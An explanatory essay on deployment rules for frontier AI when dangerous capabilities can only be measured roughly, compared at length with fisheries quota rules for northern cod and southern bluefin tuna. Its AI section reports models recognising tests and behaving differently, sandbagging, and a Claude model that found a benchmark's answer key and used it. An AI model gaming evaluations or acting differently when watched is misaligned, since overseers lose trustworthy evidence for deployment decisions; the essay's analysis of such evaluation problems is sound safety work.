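# Deployment rules for AI when dangerous capabilities can only be measured roughly

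## Why a deployment rule might do without a precise estimate

A deployment rule for artificial intelligence is a procedure, agreed in advance, that a developer or government uses to decide when to release a model, restrict it or stop scaling it up. Such rules mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Many of these systems' abilities can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that helps chemists find new medicines might also help terrorists find new toxins. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

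The hard case is when a developer has finished a model and the test results indicate danger without showing how much. Suppose the model answers most of the questions biologists ask about dangerous pathogens, but nobody knows whether those answers would enable a novice to do the laboratory work. Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and protection of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

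One response is to agree on what to do at each level of something easier to observe than the danger itself, rather than trying to measure the danger exactly. Fisheries managers do this with harvest control rules, which are formulas for setting a catch limit from survey results even though nobody can count all the fish.

### The parts of a rule and its two errors

A decision rule consists of a signal, a trigger, an action and a review. The signal is the quantity that people measure in place of the danger itself, and the trigger is the value of that signal at which they must act. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which has all four parts. Anthropic was to test its models at every fourfold increase in training compute (the review) and compare their results on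 tasks related to weapons and autonomy (the signal) with a described level of ability (the trigger). If a model had reached that level, the company was to add safety measures before scaling further (the action).

Companies differ a good deal over what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some set a single response, such as "do not release" or "stop development", while others set a graduated series of specific security and deployment standards. The case for deciding thresholds and responses beforehand is mostly about incentives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company with a finished model has strong reasons to conclude that its risk is acceptable, and a limit set earlier leaves less room for that. Companies resist such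 limits for the same reason. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that codified triggers take away discretion that managers may want under competitive pressure.

A developer who follows such a rule can err by acting too late or by acting without need. If the developer acts too late, a dangerous model is in use with inadequate safeguards, and harm may build up before the next measurement. Repairs after release disrupt people who depend on the model, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Kasirzadeh attributes this error partly to testing models one at a time, since several models that each fall below a threshold might exceed it in combination.

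Needless action delays useful work and burdens legitimate users with filters and refusals. Mengesha argues that false alarms also erode the rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, which can make late action more likely in the future.

How much precision the decision requires depends on the ratio of these costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of acting too late, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of acting without need. Acting is cheaper when

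$$p > \frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}} + C_{\text{late}}}$$

If acting too late is twenty times as bad as acting needlessly, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%. A developer who cannot tell whether *p* is 10% or 60% still knows to act, because both are above the cut-off. A more precise estimate would help only if *p* were near 5%. A rule might therefore do without one, though the argument depends heavily on the factor of twenty, which no test can supply. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between the two errors as a normative choice on which people will disagree.

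### Why capability estimates are rough

A test shows what the testers managed to get a model to do, so the result is usually a lower bound on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that the findings of red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses, vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model may use. A test that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that risk is low. Users can also get more out of a model after release, by connecting it to other software or by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

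Even the wording of a question can affect how capable a model appears. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. Using the same set of questions for every model, instead of the best set for each, lowered the measured ability by up to 0.08. Some questions that worked well for one model produced near-chance scores for another.

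Saturation also limits how precisely a test can measure capability. Once many models score close to the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes them, and the next model may be slightly or vastly more capable with the same score.

Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, all twelve models told tests from real use well above chance, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Those scores measure how well models make the distinction when asked, not how often they make it unprompted. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that in tests for covert rule-breaking, the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. Written reasoning probably understates how often models recognise tests.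 *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined models' internal representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's results. Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert behaviour became more common when the experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation. This is fairly direct evidence that recognition matters. The evidence from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, is weaker. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes across the benchmark. In one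 episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, but went ahead anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which replicates test recognition on 37 open models, warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Most of this concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. For dangerous capabilities, the worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Scores can also be too high. In an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. A score obtained this way is a poor guide to research skill. Because scores can be wrong in either direction, testers can't add a fixed correction to all of them.

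Finally, careful studies take time, so a newer model may be out before the results are published. Li and colleagues published in September 2026, and the strongest performer in their comparison was Claude Opus 4.6. Vishwarupe and colleagues were already citing Anthropic's safety documentation for Opus 4.7 by May. A trial that follows human volunteers through weeks of laboratory work will tend to lag further behind.

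### Rules that need a risk estimate and rules that do not

Other industries often set limits on risk itself, which Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds. They give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack of a given size by more than some number of percentage points.

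Risk thresholds are attractive because they refer to what people care about. They also allow a common unit for different dangers, so that a company doesn't accept far more risk from hacking than from pathogens merely because it wrote the two thresholds at different times. But someone has to estimate the risk, and in 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged such estimates highly unreliable. There were few past incidents to learn from, companies knew what their models could do while governments held the intelligence about malicious actors, and a company facing a hard limit had a motive to produce a low number. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds (descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards), and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought a risk threshold should inform a decision but not be the sole basis of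 a strict rule.

Risk estimation has improved in the two years since, but not enough to reverse that advice. Ziosi and colleagues describe attempts to break an attack into steps, estimate how each would go without AI, use test results to judge how much a model changes it, and combine these estimates into an overall figure. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk. Estimates for loss of control over AI systems have no relevant historical record to start from. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical" as a risk estimate, which can't be compared with a numerical limit such as one in a million. Companies still mostly use capability thresholds, which tend to reflect whether harm is possible but not how likely it is.

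An alternative is to choose a rule that would work reasonably well whichever forecast turns out to be right. Mengesha contrasts "predict-then-act" planning, which requires an accurate forecast, with robust decision making. In robust decision making, analysts test candidate strategies on hundreds of plausible futures and look for the ones that perform well in many of them. People who disagree about which future is likely can then still agree on a rule.

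Somebody must still decide at what level of ability serious harm becomes plausible, but they can do that once, roughly, and before a finished model is ready for release. The remaining uncertainty is a problem. Mengesha reports that in experiments modelled on climate negotiations, cooperative investment collapsed when players were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among players who preferred to cooperate. That seems like a reason to agree on a definite trigger that everyone can observe, even where the danger level behind it stays vague.

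### The margin between trigger and danger

How far short of the danger level should the trigger lie? A simple formula is to act when

$$x + g \cdot d + k \cdot s \ge L$$

The terms are as follows.

- $x$ is the measured signal, for instance a score on a test of laboratory knowledge.
- $g$ is the growth of the signal per month, from one model or version to the next.
- $d$ is the lead time in months: the time until the next review plus the time needed to put safeguards in place.
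- $s$ is the measurement error, as a standard deviation in the units of the signal.
- $k$ is the chosen caution, the number of standard deviations to allow for.
- $L$ is the danger level, in the same units.

The margin is $g \cdot d + k \cdot s$, so the trigger is $L - g \cdot d - k \cdot s$. If measurement errors are normally distributed, $k$ can be calculated from how bad each of the two wrong decisions would be. A cut-off of 1/21 gives a $k$ of about 1.67, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.67 standard deviations a little under 5% of the time.

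In an invented example, a test has a danger level of 80 points and an error of 5 points. Scores grow by 2 points a month, reviews come every three months, and safeguards take another three months to build. The developer then needs a margin of 12 points for growth and about 8 for error, which puts the trigger just below 60. A model that scores 59 passes. Its expected score is 65 at the next review and 71 by the time the safeguards are ready, which leaves about 9 points for error. If growth doubles to 4 points a month, the trigger falls below 48. If growth stays at 2 points but safeguards take only one month to build, the trigger rises to about 64. A developer can therefore set a higher trigger by preparing its safeguards early, without learning anything new about the model.

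The European code requires a similar safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that it must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, which corresponds to $g \cdot d$, and for limits of the assessment, such as failure to draw out an ability, which belongs with $k \cdot s$. It must also allow for users evading or switching off safeguards, which the simple formula has no term for. Company frameworks often leave out such margins. Kasirzadeh argued in 2024 for a larger buffer at the higher safety levels, which in these terms means a larger $k$.

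The formula is weakest when errors are all in the same direction. Repeating a test reduces random error, but if a model holds back in tests, every repetition will be off in the same direction. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that an average score over mixed conditions is not enough to determine how much behaviour differs between testing and use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, under a limit of 10%, but separate evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points. The rate in use would then be 25%. A margin based only on the scatter between test runs would not account for this bias, so $s$ has to include a judgement about bias and about how well anyone knows $L$.

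The rule described so far uses the level of a signal, and people act when the reading comes close enough to a danger level. Under a trend rule, they act when the signal climbs faster than an agreed pace. A trend rule needs no figure for $L$, and a constant bias cancels out because it affects the earlier and later readings equally. But the estimated trend is noisy. If each reading has an error of 5 points, a growth rate from two readings three months apart has an error of about 2.4 points a month, more than the 2 points of growth in the example. A trend rule would also miss a slow climb past the danger level, and if the test were saturated, scores would stay flat while ability kept rising. The bias may not be constant either, since newer models are better at recognising tests.

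A precautionary rule requires safeguards until developers can rule out serious danger. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model, so a result in the "zone of ambiguity" between a clear pass and a clear fail is enough to require safeguards.

Adaptive management means using several competing models of a system to choose actions, then adjusting the weight given to each model based on what happens. American wildlife managers set duck-hunting rules this way. Every year they compare each model's forecast with a new count of mallards and update the weights.

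## Fishing quotas set from survey trends: northern cod and southern bluefin tuna

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where they once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to the latest assessment from Fisheries and Oceans Canada (DFO), *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles and began to set quotas by a method that seemed cautious. Each year, government scientists estimated the size of the stock, and the fisheries department aimed for a quota of a little under a fifth of it.

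Any error in the estimate carried over into the quota. Suppose scientists estimate a stock of 1,000,000 tonnes and the department allows boats to take 18% of it, or 180,000 tonnes. If there are really only 500,000 tonnes of cod, the boats take 36%. The stock then shrinks, and unless the next estimate reflects the decline, boats filling the same quota take an even larger share the following year.

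### How the estimates of northern cod went wrong

Scientists estimated the size of the stock mostly from the ages of the fish that boats landed. If boats land a thousand eight-year-old cod this year, at least a thousand seven-year-olds must have been alive last year, so scientists can gradually work out past numbers from catch records. The current stock is much harder to estimate this way because boats have not yet caught most of the young fish. For that, scientists used research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers, measured in tonnes of cod per hour of fishing.

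The catch rates were misleading because trawler crews don't fish at random. They look for dense groups of cod, and better sonar helped them find these groups in the 1980s. Cod also crowded together as their numbers fell. If a stock spread evenly over ten equal patches of sea shrinks to three patches at the same density, crews who find those three will catch as much per hour as before, even though 70% of the fish are gone. A research vessel trawling at random points across all ten patches would record the fall, but such surveys are noisy, and an unusually high result in 1986 made the stock look healthier than it was. Inshore fishermen, who used fixed traps and nets and couldn't follow the fish, complained of poor catches well before the official estimates changed.

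In 1989 the department's scientists sharply lowered their estimates and concluded that boats had been taking at least twice the intended share for years. If the catch records were right, there had been only about half as many fish as assumed when the quotas were set. A margin for random error would not have helped much, because the catch rates overstated the stock every year. The scientists calculated that returning to the intended share would require cutting the quota from 266,000 tonnes in 1988 to 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000 tonnes. The collapse was therefore caused not only by bad estimates but also by the lack of any requirement to act on a better one.

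The government closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, putting around 30,000 people out of work. The closure was supposed to last two years but lasted 32.

It is still uncertain how much of the collapse was due to fishing. In DFO's current model, the share of cod surviving natural causes each year fell from more than 67% to a low of about 8% in 1992–94 (instantaneous mortality rates of below 0.4 and about 2.5). The water was unusually cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. If the model is right, a correct quota in the late 1980s would have left more cod alive but might not have prevented a crash. In the same model, though, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did through most of the 1950s to 1980s, so the stock had little in reserve when natural mortality rose.

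The stock has since recovered a good deal. DFO estimates that spawning fish weighed 542,000 tonnes in total at the start of 2026 (95% interval 423,000 to 696,000), up from 284,000 tonnes in 2022. It gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", the highest of three bands Canada uses. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, and SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* lists the quotas since: 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

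Some of the improvement comes from changes in how scientists measure the stock. DFO has repeatedly lowered its estimate of the level below which the stock would be in serious trouble, and it warns that the stock's status has tended to improve at each assessment by more than the change in tonnage supports. Fishermen have also returned fewer tags from marked cod than scientists expected, which suggests lighter fishing than the catch records and surveys do. *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) found that DFO's model was underestimating the stock, the opposite of the error of the 1980s. For 2026, scientists stabilized the estimates by leaving out all tagging data since 2020, though they don't yet know why the returns fell.

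DFO projects that with no fishing, the stock would have a 79% chance of being in the healthy zone at the start of 2029. With yearly removals of about 64,000 tonnes, that chance would fall to 60%, and there would be a 44% chance that the stock had shrunk since 2026. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the new quota, arguing that these uncertainties call for more precaution. DFO has not yet defined a target or a maximum removal rate for northern cod, both of which a full harvest control rule would need.

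### Targets, limits and a sliding scale

A few weeks before Canada closed the cod fishery, governments at the Rio Earth Summit agreed that a lack of full scientific knowledge is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, 2016) traces how this precautionary principle turned into formulas. An annex to the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement, negotiated from 1993 to 1995, requires states to set two reference points for each stock they fish. Kvamsdal and colleagues regard this annex as the real start of globally agreed harvest control rules.

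The limit reference point is the level at which the stock is in danger, for instance because too few adults remain to replace the fish that die. The target reference point is the level that managers want the stock to fluctuate around. Managers often define both in terms of the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. Canada normally sets the limit at 40% of the stock size that produces this yield, and the bottom of the healthy zone at 80%.

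Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for such rules, recommends in its guide *Harvest Strategies* that the limit depend only on biology, while the target may also reflect economic and social aims. It recommends setting the two further apart where monitoring is poor. In many fisheries, managers start to reduce fishing at a trigger between the two, which leaves a margin above the limit.

Managers don't always keep a gap between their targets and the overfishing threshold. *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (National Research Council, 1998) found that for many depleted American stocks, the thresholds had become de facto targets. Allowing fishing right up to the threshold left no room for an overestimate of the stock or a year of unusually warm water.

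Under the most common type of rule, managers reduce the rate of fishing in a straight line once the stock falls below the trigger, and stop at the limit. If $B$ is the estimated stock, the permitted rate between the two points is

$$F = F_{\text{max}} \times \frac{B - B_{\text{limit}}}{B_{\text{trigger}} - B_{\text{limit}}}$$

Above the trigger, the rate stays at $F_{\text{max}}$. For Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska, boats may take up to 20% of the stock when it is at least 38,875 tonnes, and none when it is below 19,958 tonnes (Zahner, 2023, *Operational Harvest Control Rules*). At 38,875 tonnes, the largest catch is 7,775 tonnes. Halfway between the two points, at about 29,400 tonnes, boats may take 10%, or about 2,940 tonnes, so the catch falls by 62% when the stock is 24% smaller. Because the cuts are gradual, a small error in the stock estimate changes the quota a little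 instead of deciding between a full season and none.

The margin can be large. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Studies of Harvest Strategies in Global Fisheries* describes the rule for sardines off the American West Coast. Managers subtract 150,000 tonnes from the estimated stock, let boats take 5% to 15% of the rest depending on the sea temperature, and adjust the catch for the share of the stock in American waters. Fishing therefore stops at 150,000 tonnes, three times the level below which managers consider the stock overfished. When the rule closed the fishery in 2015–16, the industry had expected the closure and generally supported it.

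Much of a rule's appeal to managers is political. Kvamsdal and colleagues compare managers to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to temptation. They think rules have probably made unpopular cuts easier to defend. But in all six fisheries they examined, extra provisions weakened the link between the signal and the catch. British Columbia's sablefish rule has a similar provision. It cuts the catch to zero at the limit, but managers also set a minimum quota of 1,992 tonnes, which they used in 2015–16.

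Closing a fishery on time doesn't guarantee a recovery either. The Prince William Sound herring crashed in the early 1990s, a few years after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and boats have caught almost none since. The herring have not returned to their former numbers, possibly because of a viral disease, and the closure has cost nearby communities more than $250 million. The stock has passed the reopening level several times, but the state's managers kept the fishery closed.

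### The "2 over 3" rule

The sliding scale still requires an estimate of the stock's size. The estimate for northern cod was wrong, and for many stocks there is too little data to make one. Fisheries scientists have therefore developed empirical rules, which set quotas directly from survey results.

One of the simplest comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments on catches. From 2012 it used the "2 over 3" rule for stocks with a survey but no reliable estimate of their size:

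$$\text{next catch} = \text{last catch} \times \frac{\text{mean of the last two survey values}}{\text{mean of the three before}}$$

Suppose the last five surveys gave 105, 100, 95, 90 and 80. The mean of the last two is 85 and the mean of the three before is 100. If the last catch was 10,000 tonnes, the next is 10,000 × 85/100 = 8,500 tonnes. ICES also capped changes at 20%, which kept the next catch between 8,000 and 12,000 tonnes. If it didn't know whether a stock was in good condition, it could take off a further 20% as a precaution.

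The rule depends on the trend in the survey, so a constant error cancels out and nobody needs to know what share of the stock the survey catches.

When ICES scientists tested the rule on simulated stocks, they found several faults. The most serious is that the rule has no target stock size. If earlier overfishing has reduced a stock to a tenth of its natural size and the stock stays there, the ratio is 1 and the catch never changes. The rule tends to keep a stock at the size it was when managers adopted the rule, and the risk of collapse can build up over the years.

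The rule also reacts late and then too much. If a stock shrinks by 10% a year, the ratio is about 0.77, because the two averages lie two and a half years apart. Without the 20% cap, a manager who applied the rule every year would cut the catch by 23% each time, over twice the rate at which the stock is shrinking. After the stock levels off, the ratio stays below 1 for three more years. When the stock recovers, the same thing happens in reverse, so catches and stock can swing up and down together. The cap dampens the swings, but it also delays cuts when a stock is falling fast. The rule did worst for short-lived species, since their numbers can change completely before the averages reflect the change.

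In 2022 ICES replaced the rule, for slow-growing and moderately slow-growing species, with a formula that keeps the old ratio and adds three factors:

$$\text{next catch} = \text{last catch} \times r \times f \times b \times m$$

- $r$ is the old "2 over 3" ratio.
- $f$ compares the average length of the fish caught with the length that scientists would expect under sustainable fishing. Heavy fishing leaves fewer old, large fish, so $f$ falls below 1.
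- $b$ is a safeguard for small stocks. It equals 1 unless the latest survey value is below a trigger, normally 1.4 times the lowest value on record, and then falls in proportion.
- $m$ is a fixed reduction for caution, 0.95 for the slowest-growing species and 0.90 for somewhat faster ones.

In the example above, suppose that $f$ is 0.95, the lowest survey value on record is 70 and the species grows slowly. The trigger is 98 and the latest value is 80, so $b$ is about 0.82. The next catch is about 6,260 tonnes instead of 8,500. ICES also changed the cap so that catches can fall by up to 30% or rise by up to 20%, and the cap doesn't apply when the survey is below the trigger. Faster-growing species have separate rules. The new formula still needs no stock estimate, but it uses information about the stock's level as well as its trend.

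### Southern bluefin tuna: from failed talks to an agreed procedure

Southern bluefin tuna are large, slow-maturing fish that migrate through the southern oceans. Several countries catch them, and since 1994 they have negotiated quotas in the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010) recall in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* that the members struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total catch because the assessments were so uncertain. Serdy (2016) recounts a related dispute over Japan's experimental fishing, which Australia and New Zealand took to international arbitration.

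CCSBT attributes the breakdown to poor knowledge of the stock's condition, disagreement among members about how to resolve the uncertainty, rival assessment methods, and the lack of an agreed method for turning scientific advice into a quota. A better assessment would have addressed only part of this. As long as the quota depended on the assessment, each country had a reason to favour whichever assessment suited it.

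In 2002 the commission started work on a management procedure, which is a harvest control rule together with the data and calculations it uses. *Salvaged pearls*, a 2008 account of this first attempt, reports that the scientific committee reached a consensus in 2005. The attempt then failed unexpectedly, after reviews in 2006 indicated that boats had caught far more tuna than countries had reported. Some members disputed the findings, which left the scientists without an agreed history of catches, the most basic input to their models. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the scientists had to start again.

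The members adopted the second attempt, the Bali Procedure, in 2011. It aimed for at least a 70% chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20% of its unfished size by 2035. The stock was then at about 5%, according to CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*. The procedure used an aerial survey of young tuna and the catch rates of longline boats. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) calls it the first comprehensively evaluated procedure for an internationally managed tuna stock.

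### Testing a rule on simulated stocks

The commission chose the procedure by simulation testing, which fisheries scientists call management strategy evaluation. Walter, Peterson and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *When to conduct, and when not to conduct, management strategy evaluations* that the simulation must be a closed loop. Analysts feed the catch from each candidate rule back into the simulated stock, so that today's quota affects next year's survey and therefore the next quota.

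The managers start with objectives that an analyst can measure, such as "a 70% chance of reaching 20% of unfished size by 2035" rather than "a healthy stock." The analyst can measure that chance by counting the simulated runs that reach the target size by 2035. Managers also usually want catches to be both large and steady, and these aims conflict.

Next the scientists build simulated stocks, or operating models. They build one for each plausible combination of birth rate, natural mortality, past catches and so on, instead of choosing the assessment they find most likely, and drop those that can't reproduce the historical data. There may be hundreds. For southern bluefin tuna they range from pessimistic to optimistic, and CCSBT also includes plausible levels of illegal and unreported catch. The countries could therefore include all their rival views in the test and stop arguing over which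 assessment was correct.

The analysts then run each candidate rule on each simulated stock. In every simulated year, the computer generates a survey result by adding a realistic error to the true number of fish, then applies the rule to that result to set the catch. It removes the catch, lets the survivors grow and breed, and repeats this for simulated decades. The rule uses only the survey results, but the analysts know the true numbers, so they can check how often the stock reached its target or fell below its limit.

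The results are usually trade-offs. The National Research Council describes a simple way to weigh average catch $Y$ against its year-to-year variation $SD$, by choosing the rule with the highest value of $(1 - p)Y - p\,SD$, where $p$ is the weight managers give to stability. If one rule gives an average of 100,000 tonnes with a standard deviation of 30,000, and another gives 90,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, the first is better when $p$ is below one third and the second is better when it is above. Managers and the people who depend on the fishery have to choose $p$, because the simulation can't supply it.

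Finally, the managers choose a rule and keep it fixed. The members of CCSBT agreed not to change the specification of their current procedure after selecting it, because any change would produce an untested rule.

Zahner simulated ten rules for managing the Prince William Sound herring over thirty years. Sliding-scale rules managed the stock adequately, including one that allowed fishing at lower stock levels than the others. Some rules that took account of recent changes in the stock also did well, although few fisheries use them.

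Such testing is slow and expensive. Walter and colleagues estimate that one or two analysts can do a basic test in two to twelve months, while a test involving everyone with a stake in the fishery takes six months to three years or longer. They recommend the full version mainly when a binding decision is pending and people are in serious conflict. Southern bluefin tuna met both conditions. Its formula took nine years to develop, but the old method had already failed for almost that long.

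### The Cape Town Procedure

The Bali Procedure couldn't run without the aerial survey, which ended in the late 2010s. In 2019 the commission adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which has used three signals to set quotas since 2021.

The first is the number of two-year-old tuna. Scientists take a tiny piece of tissue from several thousand of them and release the fish alive. A year later they take samples from three-year-olds in the catch and look for matching DNA. If they tagged $T$ fish, sampled $S$ later and found $R$ matches, the estimated number is

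$$N = \frac{T \times S}{R}$$

In 2016 researchers tagged 2,952 fish, sampled 15,389 and found 20 matches between the two groups, which gives an estimate of about 2.27 million two-year-olds. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the number of matches, so it was about 22% that year. In the next two years they found 67 and 66 matches, which gave estimates of 1.15 and 1.14 million, each with an error of about 12%.

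The second signal is the catch rate of Japanese longliners, corrected for factors such as where they fished. Catch rates misled the scientists in Newfoundland, but here they are only one of three signals, which is reassuring.

The third is kinship. Scientists compare the DNA of thousands of adults and juveniles to find parent-offspring pairs and juveniles that share one parent. The fewer adults there are, the more likely any one of them is to be the parent of a given juvenile. A small model of the population uses the number of related pairs to estimate the trend in adults, without assuming that boats find fish at a constant rate.

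The quota formula, which CCSBT publishes in full, is

$$Q_{\text{next}} = Q_{\text{current}} \times (1 + \Delta_{\text{catch rate}} + \Delta_{\text{kin}}) \times \Delta_{\text{young}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{young}}$ is 1, meaning no change, if the average number of two-year-olds over up to five years is between 1.0 and 2.6 million. The average gives more weight to years with more matches. For the three years above it is about 1.29 million, so young fish had no effect on the first quota. Outside that range, the formula deliberately responds more strongly to low averages than to high ones. An average 25% below the lower bound cuts the quota by 35%, while one 25% above the upper bound raises it by only 6%.

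$\Delta_{\text{catch rate}}$ is likewise zero within a fixed range. $\Delta_{\text{kin}}$ is 1.25 times the difference between the yearly growth of the adult stock and a minimum growth rate of 0.1%. If adults increase by 5% a year and the other two signals are within their ranges, a quota of 20,647 tonnes rises by about 6%, to roughly 21,900. As the stock reaches its rebuilding target, the formula becomes much less sensitive to the catch rate and the kinship trend, so that the quota stabilizes.

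Each quota lasts three years and can differ from the previous one by at most 3,000 tonnes. The commission doesn't make changes of less than 100 tonnes. It tuned the procedure to give the stock a 50% chance of reaching 30% of its unfished level by 2035, and kept the older objective of a 70% chance of reaching 20%.

CCSBT also carries out a full stock assessment every three years to check whether the stock is rebuilding, but it uses the formula to set the quota. Quota negotiations therefore can't be reopened each time scientists revise their estimate of the stock. The approach still depends on stock models, because scientists used them to build the simulations.

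The procedure's main weakness is delay. Each count of two-year-olds takes about two years from tagging to result, so the quota calculated in 2025 could only use fish tagged by 2023, and it will apply until 2029. That delay is tolerable for a fish that matures slowly but would be reckless for sardines. The data can also get worse. CCSBT reports that Australia's purse-seine boats now catch mainly two-year-olds instead of three-year-olds, which may make the second set of DNA samples harder to collect.

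So far the results are good. The yearly quota rose from 10,449 tonnes in 2012 to 17,647 in 2018 and stayed there until 2023. For 2024–2026 it was 20,647 tonnes, the figure the procedure produced, according to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025). At its October 2026 meeting in Brussels, the commission set 23,647 tonnes for 2027–2029, the largest increase the formula permits. Boats reported catching 18,891 tonnes in 2025, which was within that year's quota.

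The southern bluefin stock reached about 20% of its original spawning weight in 2020. The 2026 assessment uses a slightly different measure, total reproductive output, and puts it at 28% of its unfished level, with a range of 21% to 37%, up from 23% in 2023. The 2026 estimate is about equal to the level that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. According to CCSBT, the stock should reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early.

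These figures probably overstate how precisely the recovery is known. They come from successive assessments with different data, and the weight of fish aged ten and over has barely changed lately, from 22% of its initial value in CCSBT (2025), which relied on the 2023 assessment, to 23% in 2026. There was also no second stock kept under the old system for comparison. The low quotas of the early years and some good years for young fish may account for much of the recovery. Negotiators could in principle have agreed on low quotas without a formula, though they had tried for years and failed.

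The formula doesn't cover how member countries divide the catch. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports that this is now the contentious issue.

### When scientists may set the rule aside

A simulation test covers only the situations its designers thought of, so most procedures include a clause that lets people override the formula in exceptional circumstances. Without one, managers may have to follow the formula even when its data no longer make sense. But if the clause is too loose, people can use it to escape any quota they dislike.

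CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* specifies who decides and in what order. Every year the scientific committee checks whether something has affected the signals, whether the stock or the fishery differs substantially from what the simulations assumed, and whether catches have exceeded the quota. Exceptional circumstances include a missing signal, important new knowledge about the fish, or a survey result outside the range containing 95% of simulated results.

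If the committee finds such circumstances, it considers how severe they are. It may recommend a different quota, ask for more data or ask for a review of the procedure. If the danger is that the quota is too high, the formula's figure should be an upper bound, so that the exception can only reduce the catch. The committee then advises the commission, which decides. The clause explicitly excludes "tinkering", or small adjustments to a quota that somebody dislikes.

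In practice the scientists have rarely wanted to change the quota. In 2012 the aerial survey found very few young tuna, a result at the edge of the simulated range. The committee left the quota alone and asked for further analysis, pointing out that the Bali Procedure had coped with several years of few young fish in the simulations. In 2026 the committee declared exceptional circumstances because the 2025 catch rate was above the tested range, but it judged the risk to the stock low and kept its advice of 23,647 tonnes.

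That decision may deserve more scrutiny than the one in 2012. Newfoundland's trawlers reported good catch rates while the cod were disappearing, so an unexpectedly high catch rate may not mean there are more fish. The committee had better grounds for optimism than Canada did, because most of its other indicators were also positive.

For Greenland halibut in the north-west Atlantic, the equivalent clause took effect every year from 2011 until at least when Pew Charitable Trusts wrote its case studies, because two of the surveys kept giving extreme results. An exception that applies every year suggests that the simulations covered too narrow a range and should be redone. CCSBT reviews its procedure every six years for this reason. In the next review, in 2027, it will also consider whether it can afford to maintain the quality of its signals. The options include smaller surveys and less frequent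 sampling.

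## Mallard hunting rules revised every year

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna stopped arguing over rival assessments by agreeing on a fixed formula. American duck managers, who had a similar argument, kept their rival models in use and changed how much they relied on each one after every new duck count.

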